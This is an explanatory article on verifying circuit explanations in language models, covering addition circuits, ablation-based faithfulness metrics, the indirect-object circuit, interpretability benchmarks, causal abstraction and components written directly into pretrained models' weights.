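# Verifying circuit explanations and compiled components in language models

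## What circuits, faithful explanations and compiled components are

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. What it does depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. Nobody chooses these numbers one by one, so a model can add or translate without its makers knowing what steps it follows. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover those steps from the weights. Researchers usually present what they find as a circuit, a small part of the network that they say produces a given behaviour. A newer line of work starts with a program or a design instead, turns it into weights, and puts them into a model that somebody else has already trained.

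In both lines of work, part of a network can give correct answers through a mechanism other than the stated one, and checking only the answers does not reveal this.

### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. The Qwen2.5 models, small open models that recur in this literature, split numbers into digits, so "47" is two tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads this vector, called the residual stream, and adds to it rather than overwriting it, so a result from an early layer normally stays available to later ones.

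A layer contains attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, a head can copy the tens digit of a number earlier in the prompt to the position where the model is about to write the tens digit of an answer. MLP neurons work at one position at a time. Each takes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream, applies a simple function, and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The surrounding program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

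Two neurons can test whether a whole number z has reached a threshold θ. *LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) uses a pair that computes relu(z − θ + 1) − relu(z − θ), where relu(x) equals x for positive x and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 if z is at least θ and 0 if it is not. If z is the sum of two digits and θ is 10, the result is the carry in school addition. For 4 + 5, the pair gives 0 − 0 = 0, and for 7 + 5 it gives 3 − 2 = 1.

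### Circuits, ablation and KL divergence

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) treats a network as a graph. The researcher chooses what counts as a node, such as a single neuron or a whole attention head. A circuit is a subgraph containing the components and connections that the researcher hypothesises drive a particular behaviour.

To see what a circuit does by itself, researchers ablate the rest of the network. They replace the output of each component outside the circuit, since the network needs some value there to finish its computation. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over many inputs, or a value from some other input (Hadad and colleagues call this patching). If the behaviour survives, the circuit was enough to produce it, at least with that type of replacement. The type chosen affects the circuit's score considerably.

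Whether the behaviour "survives" is often a matter of degree, because a model outputs a probability distribution over tokens rather than a single answer. KL divergence measures how far a distribution Q lies from a distribution P. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the token's probability under P times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under Q. Identical distributions give zero. If a model gives two digits probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the circuit gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Circuit researchers look for a small divergence between the circuit and the full model on the behaviour they study. People who write components into models look for zero divergence from the original model on unrelated text, as a sign that the new component doesn't affect other behaviour. Both uses compare only outputs, so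 a divergence of zero doesn't establish how the outputs were produced.

### Addition, read out of weights and written into them

Column addition is a good test case because a correct method is well known, and so is where it gets hard. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so to write the first digit of 555 + 448 = 1003, it already needs a carry that starts in the rightmost column and passes through two columns whose digits sum to nine.

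In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small transformers, most with two or three layers, on addition and subtraction, and worked out how the accurate ones compute their answers. For addition, the algorithm they recovered classifies each column by its digit sum. A column that sums to 10 or more always carries, and one that sums to 8 or less never does. A column that sums to 9 is uncertain because it carries only if the column to its right carries. In 555 + 448, the units sum to 13 and carry. The tens and hundreds each sum to 9, so they carry too, and the first digit of the answer is 1. Each remaining digit is the last digit of the column sum plus any incoming carry, which gives 1003.

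Quirke and colleagues found the sub-tasks of this algorithm in all 27 of their accurate models that perform addition, although the heads responsible differ from model to model. In four of the models they also made interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another. Changing only the deciding carry changed only the answer digit that depended on it. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) describes the same special treatment of nine in the first layer of a two-layer model. The simpler model in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) had no step for carries that cascade through several columns, and it failed on such sums. Quirke and colleagues report that it answered 555 + 446 with 0901. An account of that model that included the missing step would get these sums right but would describe the model less faithfully.

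Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, added much the same arithmetic to existing models. He gave an AI coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, access to the weights of two Qwen2.5 models and let it add new heads and neurons inside their layers. One resulting part has 90 heads and 330 neurons across six layers. Some of them check that the prompt has the expected form and measure the length of the numbers. Others retrieve the next two digits to be added, a and b, and determine which columns within a window generate a carry (a sum of 10 or more) and which would pass one on (a sum of 9). The last layer raises the score of the correct digit, (a + b + c) mod 10, where c is the incoming carry. A gate multiplies the output of the new heads and neurons by zero unless its trigger is present, so the part has no effect on other text. In all ten official sessions, the agent produced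 parts that answered every test sum correctly, up to 30 digits.

A compiled component is a part added to a pretrained model, called the host model. Its weights come from a program or design, by way of a compiler or an AI agent, and not from training inside the host. Researchers use the term differently. Rivadeneira Quintero says that his modules are neither compiled nor trained, and reserves "compiled" for the output of compilers. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) uses a compiler to produce circuits that add, subtract and multiply signed numbers of 4 to 8 digits, without any training examples. Chawla and Dhiman are a borderline case. They trained a small story-writing network on its own, under restrictions that keep its arithmetic to small whole numbers, and then compiled it into 40 layers that sit in front of a Qwen3.5 model. The broad definition above covers all three, because the host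 did not learn the part in any of them.

### Right answers without the described mechanism

When someone says that a part of a network adds numbers, whether that part was found in the network or written into it, they may mean that it gives the right outputs, that it works in the way described (for example, by adding column by column and carrying digits), or that the whole model can now do something it could not do before. Authors easily move from one of these claims to another, but each needs its own evidence.

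Correct outputs do not establish which mechanism produced them. For example, a network can add two one-digit numbers with a lookup table of 100 neurons, one for each ordered pair of digits. The neuron for 7 and 5 is active only on that pair and raises the score of the answer 12. Another network could sum the digits, derive the carry with two threshold neurons, and write the tens and units separately. Both networks are right on every one-digit sum, so no test of their answers can tell them apart, even though only the second has a part that computes a carry.

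Readouts and ablations can make the table appear to contain a carry, but an interchange intervention distinguishes it from the adder. In 45 of the 100 pairs, the digits sum to ten or more. Adding up the activity of the table's 45 neurons for those pairs gives a perfect readout of the carry, and ablating them makes every sum with a carry fail. An interchange intervention instead records the carry on 7 + 5 and copies it into a run on 3 + 4. In the adder, the tens digit becomes 1 and the units digit stays at 7, so the answer is 17, which is wrong as arithmetic but exactly what the description predicts. In the table, copying the activity of the 45 neurons leaves the entries for 07 and 12 active together, with nothing to favour 17.

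As numbers grow, a table of every answer becomes too large for a model to store. Quirke and colleagues point out that five-digit addition has 10 billion possible questions, while their models have roughly 10 million parameters, so the models cannot have memorised the answers. This rules out a single complete table, but many other mechanisms remain possible. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds by combining lookup tables with estimates of the answer's rough size, according to an analysis that Quirke and colleagues cite. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes research on three open models that represent numbers along a helix and add them in a way that resembles moving the hand of a clock forward. One of those models, Llama 3.1 8B, got 98.0% of the test problems right.

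### What explanatory faithfulness asks for

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its steps match the model's steps. Formally, suppose an explanation E is an algorithm that yields an intermediate result s_i for each layer i, and a model M has activations x_i at those layers. E is explanatorily faithful to M over a distribution of inputs D to the extent that the s_i closely match the x_i on inputs from D. By this standard, the carry algorithm fails as an explanation of the lookup table, even though both always produce the same sums.

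The definition assumes that the model contains something for an explanation to be faithful to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the ur-explanation, an idealised account of the model's behaviour on the given inputs in terms of the structures it has learned. They place it at the middle of the vision scientist David Marr's three levels, between the goal of a computation and its physical implementation. In a neural network, the implementation can be inspected directly, down to every weight and multiplication. They want an algorithm detailed enough to turn into working code, with each step located in the network.

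They also adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's test for whether a pattern of activity represents some property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent. This last condition means that copying the pattern in from another input should predictably lead the model to treat the current input as having the property. The 45 neurons of the lookup table meet the first condition and arguably the second, but they fail the third because copying their activity does not make the table treat 3 + 4 as a sum with a carry.

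To judge whether an explanation has reached the ur-explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosophy of science in the longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). The argument is that the predictive success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not roughly true. Similarly, if an explanation predicts the activations at layer after layer, and the activations also behave as representations when one intervenes on them, coincidence is hard to believe. They think an existing account of how a small network does modular addition may meet this standard, but concede that other accounts do worse when checked layer by layer. They add that the significance levels used in statistical tests of circuits may be much too weak to support this inference.

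The weak point in the definition is "closely match". A carry is 0 or 1, while a layer's activations are a long list of numbers, so someone has to choose how to translate between them and how to measure distance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that one can interpret a network only at a chosen precision and under a chosen measure of precision, and they think the right choice depends on what the explanation is for. But a permissive enough translation makes a match easy to get, as the sum over 45 neurons does, and the explanation then has to be tested mostly through interventions.

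### When the whole model gains an ability

Explanatory faithfulness concerns the network alone, which maps a text to one distribution over next tokens. When people say that a model can or cannot do something, they usually mean a larger system made up of the network, the prompt and the program that runs the network repeatedly to generate text. What this system can do depends heavily on how it is prompted. With chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input to the next run, so a problem too long for one run can be spread over many.

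Rivadeneira Quintero measured this on web_of_lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 52.0% when it had to answer at once and 83.6% at best with chain of thought. With the agent's component, it scored 100.0% when answering at once. This ability is only partly new, because the original model could already solve most of these puzzles when it had room to reason. Twenty-digit addition looks more like a new ability. In a pilot of 20 such problems, the original model solved none with chain of thought. However, 19 of the 20 attempts reached the length limit without stating a final answer, so the pilot does not quite show that the model cannot do the addition.

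To be of much interest, a component also has to outperform training that takes little compute. The usual comparison is LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. Rivadeneira Quintero trained a LoRA on 25,600 practice sums of up to 12 digits, which was also the longest the agent could run. It scored 91.5% on sums of up to 12 digits, 13.0% on 13 to 20 digits and 0.0% on 21 to 30 digits. Every written component scored 100% on the test's 21- to 30-digit sums. He notes that LoRA is not the best trained method for generalizing to longer numbers.

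The written components can also get some sums wrong while working just as their designer describes, because each one follows carries only through a limited window. According to the agent's own reports, a run of 5 to 8 adjacent columns that each sum to nine can make a component fail, with the length depending on the session. In random numbers, about one column in ten sums to nine, so a given stretch of five columns all sum to nine about once in 100,000 cases, and a test on random sums will seldom include such a run.

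## Testing a circuit by switching off the rest of the model

The most common check on a circuit is to ablate everything outside it. Researchers choose prompts that call for the behaviour and a metric that measures how strongly the model shows it. They record the metric for the full model, and again with the rest of the network ablated. If the two results are close, they call the circuit faithful.

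The test checks only behavioural faithfulness, so the lookup table and the adder for one-digit sums would both pass. It can still reveal that a circuit leaves out something the behaviour depends on. The choice of prompts, metric and, above all, replacement values affects how well it does this.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for later tests in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", where a logit is a token's score before it is converted into a probability. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences made from 15 templates,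 and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The metric ignores every other word, so a circuit that ranked "the" far above both names could still score 3.56.

The circuit they found has 26 heads, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Others pass this signal to the end of the sentence, where "name mover" heads copy a name into the output. The signal makes these heads less likely to copy "John". The circuit contains 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs, which count each head once for every position in the sentence. That figure leaves out the MLP layers, even though the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer. Wang and colleagues kept all the MLP layers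 running.

Each head outside the circuit had its output replaced by its average output over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, say Ann, Paul and Sue. This keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes the clue given by the repeated name. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C runs normally, and F(M) that of the full model M. Faithfulness is |F(M) − F(C)|, which should be small. For this circuit it was 0.46, or 13% of F(M) = 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

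### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out parts that matter. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads that do not normally do this job took over. Their completeness criterion is meant to catch such omissions. It requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every subset K of the circuit C, where F measures task performance, so the circuit and the full model M should perform about equally well once the same heads are removed from both. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough for the task. A circuit made up of only the first is perfectly faithful. But if K is that whole sub-circuit, the difference is large, because nothing remains of the circuit while the full model can still do the task with the second.

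Nobody can check every subset, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million. Wang and colleagues found only small gaps when they tried random subsets and whole classes of heads. They also ran a greedy search that built K one node at a time to make the gap as large as possible. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The sets that produced these gaps mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not identify what the sets had in common.

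Minimality instead tests for components that don't belong in the circuit. For every node v in the circuit, there should be a set K of other circuit nodes for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. K is needed because a backup head has no visible effect until the heads it backs up are removed. Removing each node changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a lenient threshold because the researchers could choose a favourable K for each node.

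For comparison, they tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer the fuller circuit. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

Some of the better evidence for the explanation came from outside the ablation test. If the model detects the name that occurs twice, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised how often the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

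### Counterexamples to the criteria

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván show a problem with these definitions using an imagined three-node model. Node A does the task perfectly by itself, the other two nodes always output −1 and +1, and the model adds up all three outputs. The constants cancel, so together they contribute nothing. But zero-ablating just one of them shifts the sum and makes every answer wrong. The whole set {A, −1, +1} is therefore faithful, complete and minimal, since removing any single node drops performance from 1 to 0. A alone is also faithful, complete and minimal. The minimality score tests one node at a time, so it misses groups of nodes that could be removed together.

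Even more oddly, the circuit {A, +1} fails completeness but becomes complete when +1 is removed. This is because K may be the empty set, in which case the completeness gap equals the faithfulness gap. Any unfaithful circuit therefore counts as incomplete, even if its only fault is an extra part. The verdicts also depend on how finely the researcher divides the model. If she treats −1 and +1 as a single node, the full circuit is no longer minimal, because that node can be removed without any loss.

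Niels and Iván assume zero ablation for simplicity, and this example depends on that assumption. The mean ablation used in the GPT-2 study would leave a node that always outputs −1 unchanged, because its mean is also −1, and so would show that both constant nodes are unnecessary. The problem returns if two nodes output x and −x, with x different on every prompt, because replacing one node's output with its mean leaves the other's variation uncancelled.

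Their second example has a node B₁ that suppresses its own backup, B₂. A circuit with A and B₁ does the whole task, but it is incomplete because the full model can still do the task without B₁. Completeness therefore requires a circuit to contain every backup. Niels and Iván think there are arguments for and against this requirement. It seems better suited to disabling a behaviour than to understanding how the model normally produces it.

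### What counts as zero

When Wang and colleagues report 87%, they divide the circuit's score by the full model's. But a model with every component ablated may already score above or below zero, and a circuit should get no credit for that. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, therefore subtract the fully ablated score from both:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

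Here m is the metric, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with everything ablated. The score f is 0 for a circuit that recovers nothing and 1 for one that matches the full model. If m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model and 3.6 for the circuit, then f = (3.6 − 0.5)/(4.0 − 0.5) = 3.1/3.5, or about 0.89.

If the replacement values come from a prompt on which the other name is correct, they push the fully ablated model towards that name, and its score falls to −4.0. If the circuit still scored 3.6, f would rise to 7.6/8.0 = 0.95, although the circuit had not improved. But the same replacements would probably lower the circuit's score too. If it fell to 2.0, f would be 6.0/8.0 = 0.75. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), which looks for circuits behind refusal and flattery, uses this formula and calls a circuit faithful if f is at least 85%. By that standard,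 the invented circuit passes with the first kind of replacement but fails with the last if its score falls to 2.0.

Averages can also hide errors. Suppose the full model scores 2 and 6 on two prompts, and the circuit scores 6 and 2. Both average 4, so the ratio of the averages is a perfect 100%, even though the circuit is off by 4 on each prompt. The ratios for the individual prompts are 300% and 33%, which average 167%, so the result depends on whether the researcher averages before or after taking the ratio.

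### Six choices that move the score

Each kind of replacement value removes something different. Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including any constant signal that later layers rely on. Mean ablation removes only what varies across a chosen set of prompts, so the details of that set matter. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, averages over corrupted versions of the prompts and takes a separate mean at each token position. Resample ablation, or patching, uses the component's value from one other prompt, so it also brings in evidence for that prompt's answer. A less common method runs the model with random noise added to the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and takes the replacement values from that run. Noise and zeros can both push a network into states it never reaches in normal use.

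Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count the replacement value as one of six choices. The researcher also has to decide:

- how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads or single neurons;
- whether to replace a component's whole output (a node), only what one later component receives from it (an edge), or a whole path from input to output;
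- whether to do this at every token position or only at some;
- whether to damage a run on a normal prompt or repair a run on a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model.

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

They then retested three published circuits. For the indirect object circuit, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the method. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which left some connections active that were not in their diagram. Ablating edges at the positions named in the diagram matches the original hypothesis most closely. This gave a median score well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and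 ablating at every position lowered them further. Scores were higher for sentences that begin "John and Mary" than for those that begin "Mary and John" (with John as the giver in both), and they rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

The order of averaging made a large difference here too. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages when they computed the ratio for each prompt before averaging. The percentages for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The ratio can easily get that large when the full model barely prefers either name. For example, if the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the ratio is 20,000%. Those outliers are little evidence about the circuit, but the spread among ordinary prompts suggests that the circuit matches the model on average but not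 on many individual sentences.

The second circuit, in a four-layer model, predicts the next argument name in Python documentation. Under edge ablation, it did much better with means than with resampled values. Its score fell sharply when the test kept only the token positions named in its description, so the model probably does part of the computation at other positions. The third circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy was 0% with values resampled from an athlete in a different sport, while mean ablation of the entire model gives about 33%, the rate for guessing. The 0% result doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact and didn't claim to describe a full circuit.

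Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation suits someone who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that decision out of the circuit, which then covers only how the model picks the right name. They show the same thing in a tiny transformer whose correct circuit is known because its weights come from Tracr, a compiler for small programs. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information but resampling leaves it intact, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Three automatic search methods that relied on resampling had seemed to make mistakes on this network and on another like it. The methods made no mistakes when Miller and colleagues had all three ablate edges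 and scored them against the circuit that resampling requires.

Some of this sensitivity comes from avoidable mismatches, such as describing a circuit in terms of edges but ablating nodes. The rest comes from real differences in the question being tested. A figure like 87% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the six choices that produced it.

### Switching off the circuit itself

A high score shows that the circuit can support the behaviour when it runs alone, but not that the intact model depends on it. To test this, researchers ablate the circuit and keep the rest of the model. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* puts the result on the same scale by dividing the drop in score (the full score minus the score without the circuit) by the full score minus the fully ablated score. In the first invented example, if the model still scored 3.0 without its circuit, the result would be 1.0/3.5,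 or 0.29, meaning that the model would hardly need the circuit even though the circuit could do most of the task alone.

Papers use different terms for this quantity. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) calls it "kill" and argues that faithfulness misses it because other components may compensate for the loss of the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses "completeness" for what remains after the circuit is removed, ideally 0. This is a much simpler test than Wang and colleagues' comparison over all subsets.

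*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a case in which running heads alone and ablating them gave conflicting results. In a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters, under zero ablation, a comparison group of heads labelled "near-zero" retained more accuracy on several languages than the proposed circuit when each ran alone. But ablating the comparison group did far less harm than ablating the circuit. A set of heads can apparently score well alone because switching off the others removes interference, or because the model has spare capacity.

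### Tests against chance

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) uses statistical tests to judge whether the gap between a circuit and the full model is small enough. Three of the tests check for properties of an ideal circuit, two of which are equivalence and independence. Equivalence requires the circuit and the full model to each outperform the other about half the time, within 10 percentage points. Independence requires that, once the circuit is removed, the performance of the remaining model is statistically independent of the full model's performance on the same input.

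To test minimality, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. They repeat this many times to measure how much removing an irrelevant edge typically changes the score. A circuit edge is unnecessary if the test shows that removing it does not change the score by a larger amount than 90% of these removals do.

They applied the tests to two Tracr networks and four circuits from trained models. The four were the indirect object circuit, the documentation circuit, an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, and a greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

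| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Inputs on which the circuit beats the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (two networks) | pass | pass | pass | none, scores are identical |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass | 3% |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail | 24% |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail | 7% |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | unclear | 10% |

The last circuit passes the minimality test in the main results but fails it in the appendix, which reports that fewer than half of its edges could be distinguished from irrelevant ones. About 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

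All three tests assume that the circuit is ideal and reject this only on strong evidence, so a circuit can pass because there is too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. The equivalence test also doesn't account for how much the circuit's scores differ from the model's. The invented circuit that scored 6 and 2 where the model scored 2 and 6 meets the criterion for equivalence because it beats the model on one prompt and loses on the other.

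Two less strict tests compare each circuit with random ones. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits containing 30%. Ablating any of the four did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, ablating the greater-than or indirect object circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This effect disappeared with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues warn against judging a circuit only by the damage from ablating it.

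*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also uses random baselines. It compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit outperforms all 100 of its random sets. This test is easier to pass than a comparison with Shi and colleagues' random circuits, which were larger and built from complete paths between input and output. A small set of edges drawn at random will seldom contain even one such path.

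### Scoring a method over many sizes

A search method usually ranks edges by importance, and the researcher decides how many to keep. To compare methods without depending on this choice, Mueller and colleagues compute f for each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot f against size. The area under the curve is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), and higher is better. The area between the curve and the line f = 1 is the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), and 0 is best. A method gets a high CPR by finding components that help the model get the answer right. To get a low CMD, it must also find components that push against the right answer, since a description of the model has to include those.

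The benchmark covers indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about coloured objects and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt comes with a fixed altered prompt that supplies the replacement values. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, random rankings have a CMD of 0.75. The best method on average, a form of edge attribution patching (EAP) that estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, gets 0.03. On the harder science questions in Llama, it gets 0.22. The choice of ablation also matters during the search. A simpler version of EAP gets 0.03 on the GPT-2 task when it searches with altered prompts and 0.29 with means. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the benchmark itself scores circuits with altered prompts.

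CMD gives little weight to the small circuits that people can hope to understand, because half of the range it covers lies between 50% and 100% of the edges. The random score of 0.75 would result if f stayed at 0 up to half of the edges and then rose in a straight line to 1. A method whose circuits recovered nothing up to 2% of the edges and everything from 5% on would score about 0.03. Results at a fixed size can look much worse. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used EAP to find indirect object circuits in GPT-2 with 5% of the edges. When tested on the name order used in the search, one circuit scored −0.12 and another 0.12. These results fit poorly with EAP's 0.03 on the benchmark, though the two studies may have differed in how they selected edges or corrupted the prompts.

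*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark, with three teams and eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the rankings of several methods. Another discarded edges whose estimated effect switched between helpful and harmful across samples of the data. The best entries had a CMD of 0.02 on the GPT-2 task. Mueller and colleagues had already obtained the same CMD with a slower method that measures the effect of each edge exactly instead of estimating it. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, the method that discarded edges had a CMD of 0.45, much worse than the 0.09 for plain EAP.

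The averaged ranking reached a CPR of 2.43 on the GPT-2 task, so on average over the range of sizes, its circuits preferred the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did, relative to the ablated baseline. These circuits are good at the task but poor copies of the model. The earlier gradient method has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on the same task. These two figures must come from different selections of edges, because for any single series of circuits, an area of 1.85 under the curve implies a CMD of at least 0.85.

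Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for indirect objects. They measured how well each method separates the circuit's edges from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method with the best average CMD scored 0.71. The simpler version that searched with means scored 0.78, although it had done much worse on GPT-2.

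## Testing whether the model runs the claimed algorithm

Ablation scores show which parts of a network a behaviour depends on, but not what those parts compute. Testing a claim about the computation requires an explanation precise enough to predict what happens when an internal value changes. For example, if part of a model holds a running total, replacing that total with a different one should change the answer by a known amount.

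### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) builds a method on this idea. The researcher writes down an algorithm with named variables and assigns each variable to a place in the network, such as the activations at one layer and one token position. She then runs the algorithm and the network on one input, but replaces a variable's value and the matching activations with those from a run on a second input. If the algorithm and the network give the same output for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

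Their example is a network that adds three numbers a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b at a location L₁ and then adds c. The network answers 6 on the input 1, 2, 3. If the hypothesis is correct, L₁ holds S = 4 + 5 = 9 on the input 4, 5, 6, so copying the activations at L₁ from this second run into the first should change the answer to 9 + 3 = 12. If the network ignores L₁, the answer stays at 6.

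A network that uses S at L₁ must answer 12, but so will some networks that don't. Suppose a network adds b and c first and holds that sum at L₁. It also gets every ordinary sum right. The copied value is then 5 + 6 = 11, and adding the original a gives 12. The two networks' answers match because each number in the second input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first, so replacing any two of them adds 6. Copying from a run on 4, 5, 8 separates the two networks. S is still 9 and the predicted answer is still 12, but the network that adds b and c first now has 13 at L₁ and answers 14.

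The definition therefore requires agreement on all pairs. The 1,000 possible inputs give a million ordered pairs. The network with the other order agrees with the hypothesis on only 6.7% of them, the pairs in which a and c change by the same amount from one input to the other.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Trained networks seldom agree with a tidy algorithm on every pair, so researchers report the proportion on which they do. This is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). If x is the input of the run that receives the copied value, x′ the input that supplies it, and P the set of pairs tested, then

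IIA = (1/|P|) Σ 1[N(x; L ← x′) = A(x; S ← x′)]

Here N(x; L ← x′) is the network's output on x with the activations at L taken from its run on x′. A(x; S ← x′) is the algorithm's output on x with the value of S taken from its run on x′. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

A small logic network in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) shows how interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can differ from ordinary accuracy. The network takes two true-or-false values and is right on all four inputs. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, and each can be tested with 16 ordered pairs of inputs. The network's output matches the algorithm's in 26 of these 32 interventions, for an IIA of 81.25%. One training update on an intervened run raised this to 100% without changing any of the network's answers on runs without interventions.

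A figure like 81.25% needs a baseline, because some interventions should not change the output. In the three-number example, a network that did not use L₁ would still match the hypothesis on the 6.7% of pairs where a + b is the same for both inputs. With yes-or-no outputs, a place that plays no part in the computation can score around 50%. Geiger and colleagues therefore calculate success rates for individual places using only the pairs on which the intervention changes the algorithm's output.

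They tried the method on BERT, an early transformer, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The algorithm compares the two sentences phrase by phrase and combines the results. For each phrase, they took 1,000 examples that the model classified correctly and intervened at many candidate places in the model, using all million ordered pairs of examples at each place. They then looked for the largest set of examples within which every intervention agreed with the algorithm. For almost every phrase, at least one place had a set containing a substantial share of the 1,000 examples. An older kind of network, which did much worse on the task, had much smaller sets. The conclusion covers only the examples in the set, so BERT may handle the others differently. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) similarly divides inputs into regions where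 an abstraction holds and regions where it does not.

Geiger and colleagues also trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations. The probes could recover the relation between two phrases at nearly every location the researchers tested, but interventions changed the output as predicted at only a few. An adder they built by hand shows why. Its hidden layer holds a + b, a + b + c, and c, but the output depends only on a + b + c. A probe recovers a + b without error, even though copying in a different value of a + b doesn't change the output.

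A low IIA does not rule out the claimed algorithm. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that a researcher who tests the wrong places may miss causal structure that is there.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention puts in a value that should change the answer. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test that uses replacements that should leave the answer unchanged. An explanation of a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. For example, if L₁ holds only a + b, its activations on 1, 2, 3 should be able to replace those on 0, 3, 8, since a + b is 3 in both. If a part has no role in the explanation, its replacement activations can come from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all of these replacements together, choosing inputs at random from those the explanation allows, and measures how much performance the model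 loses.

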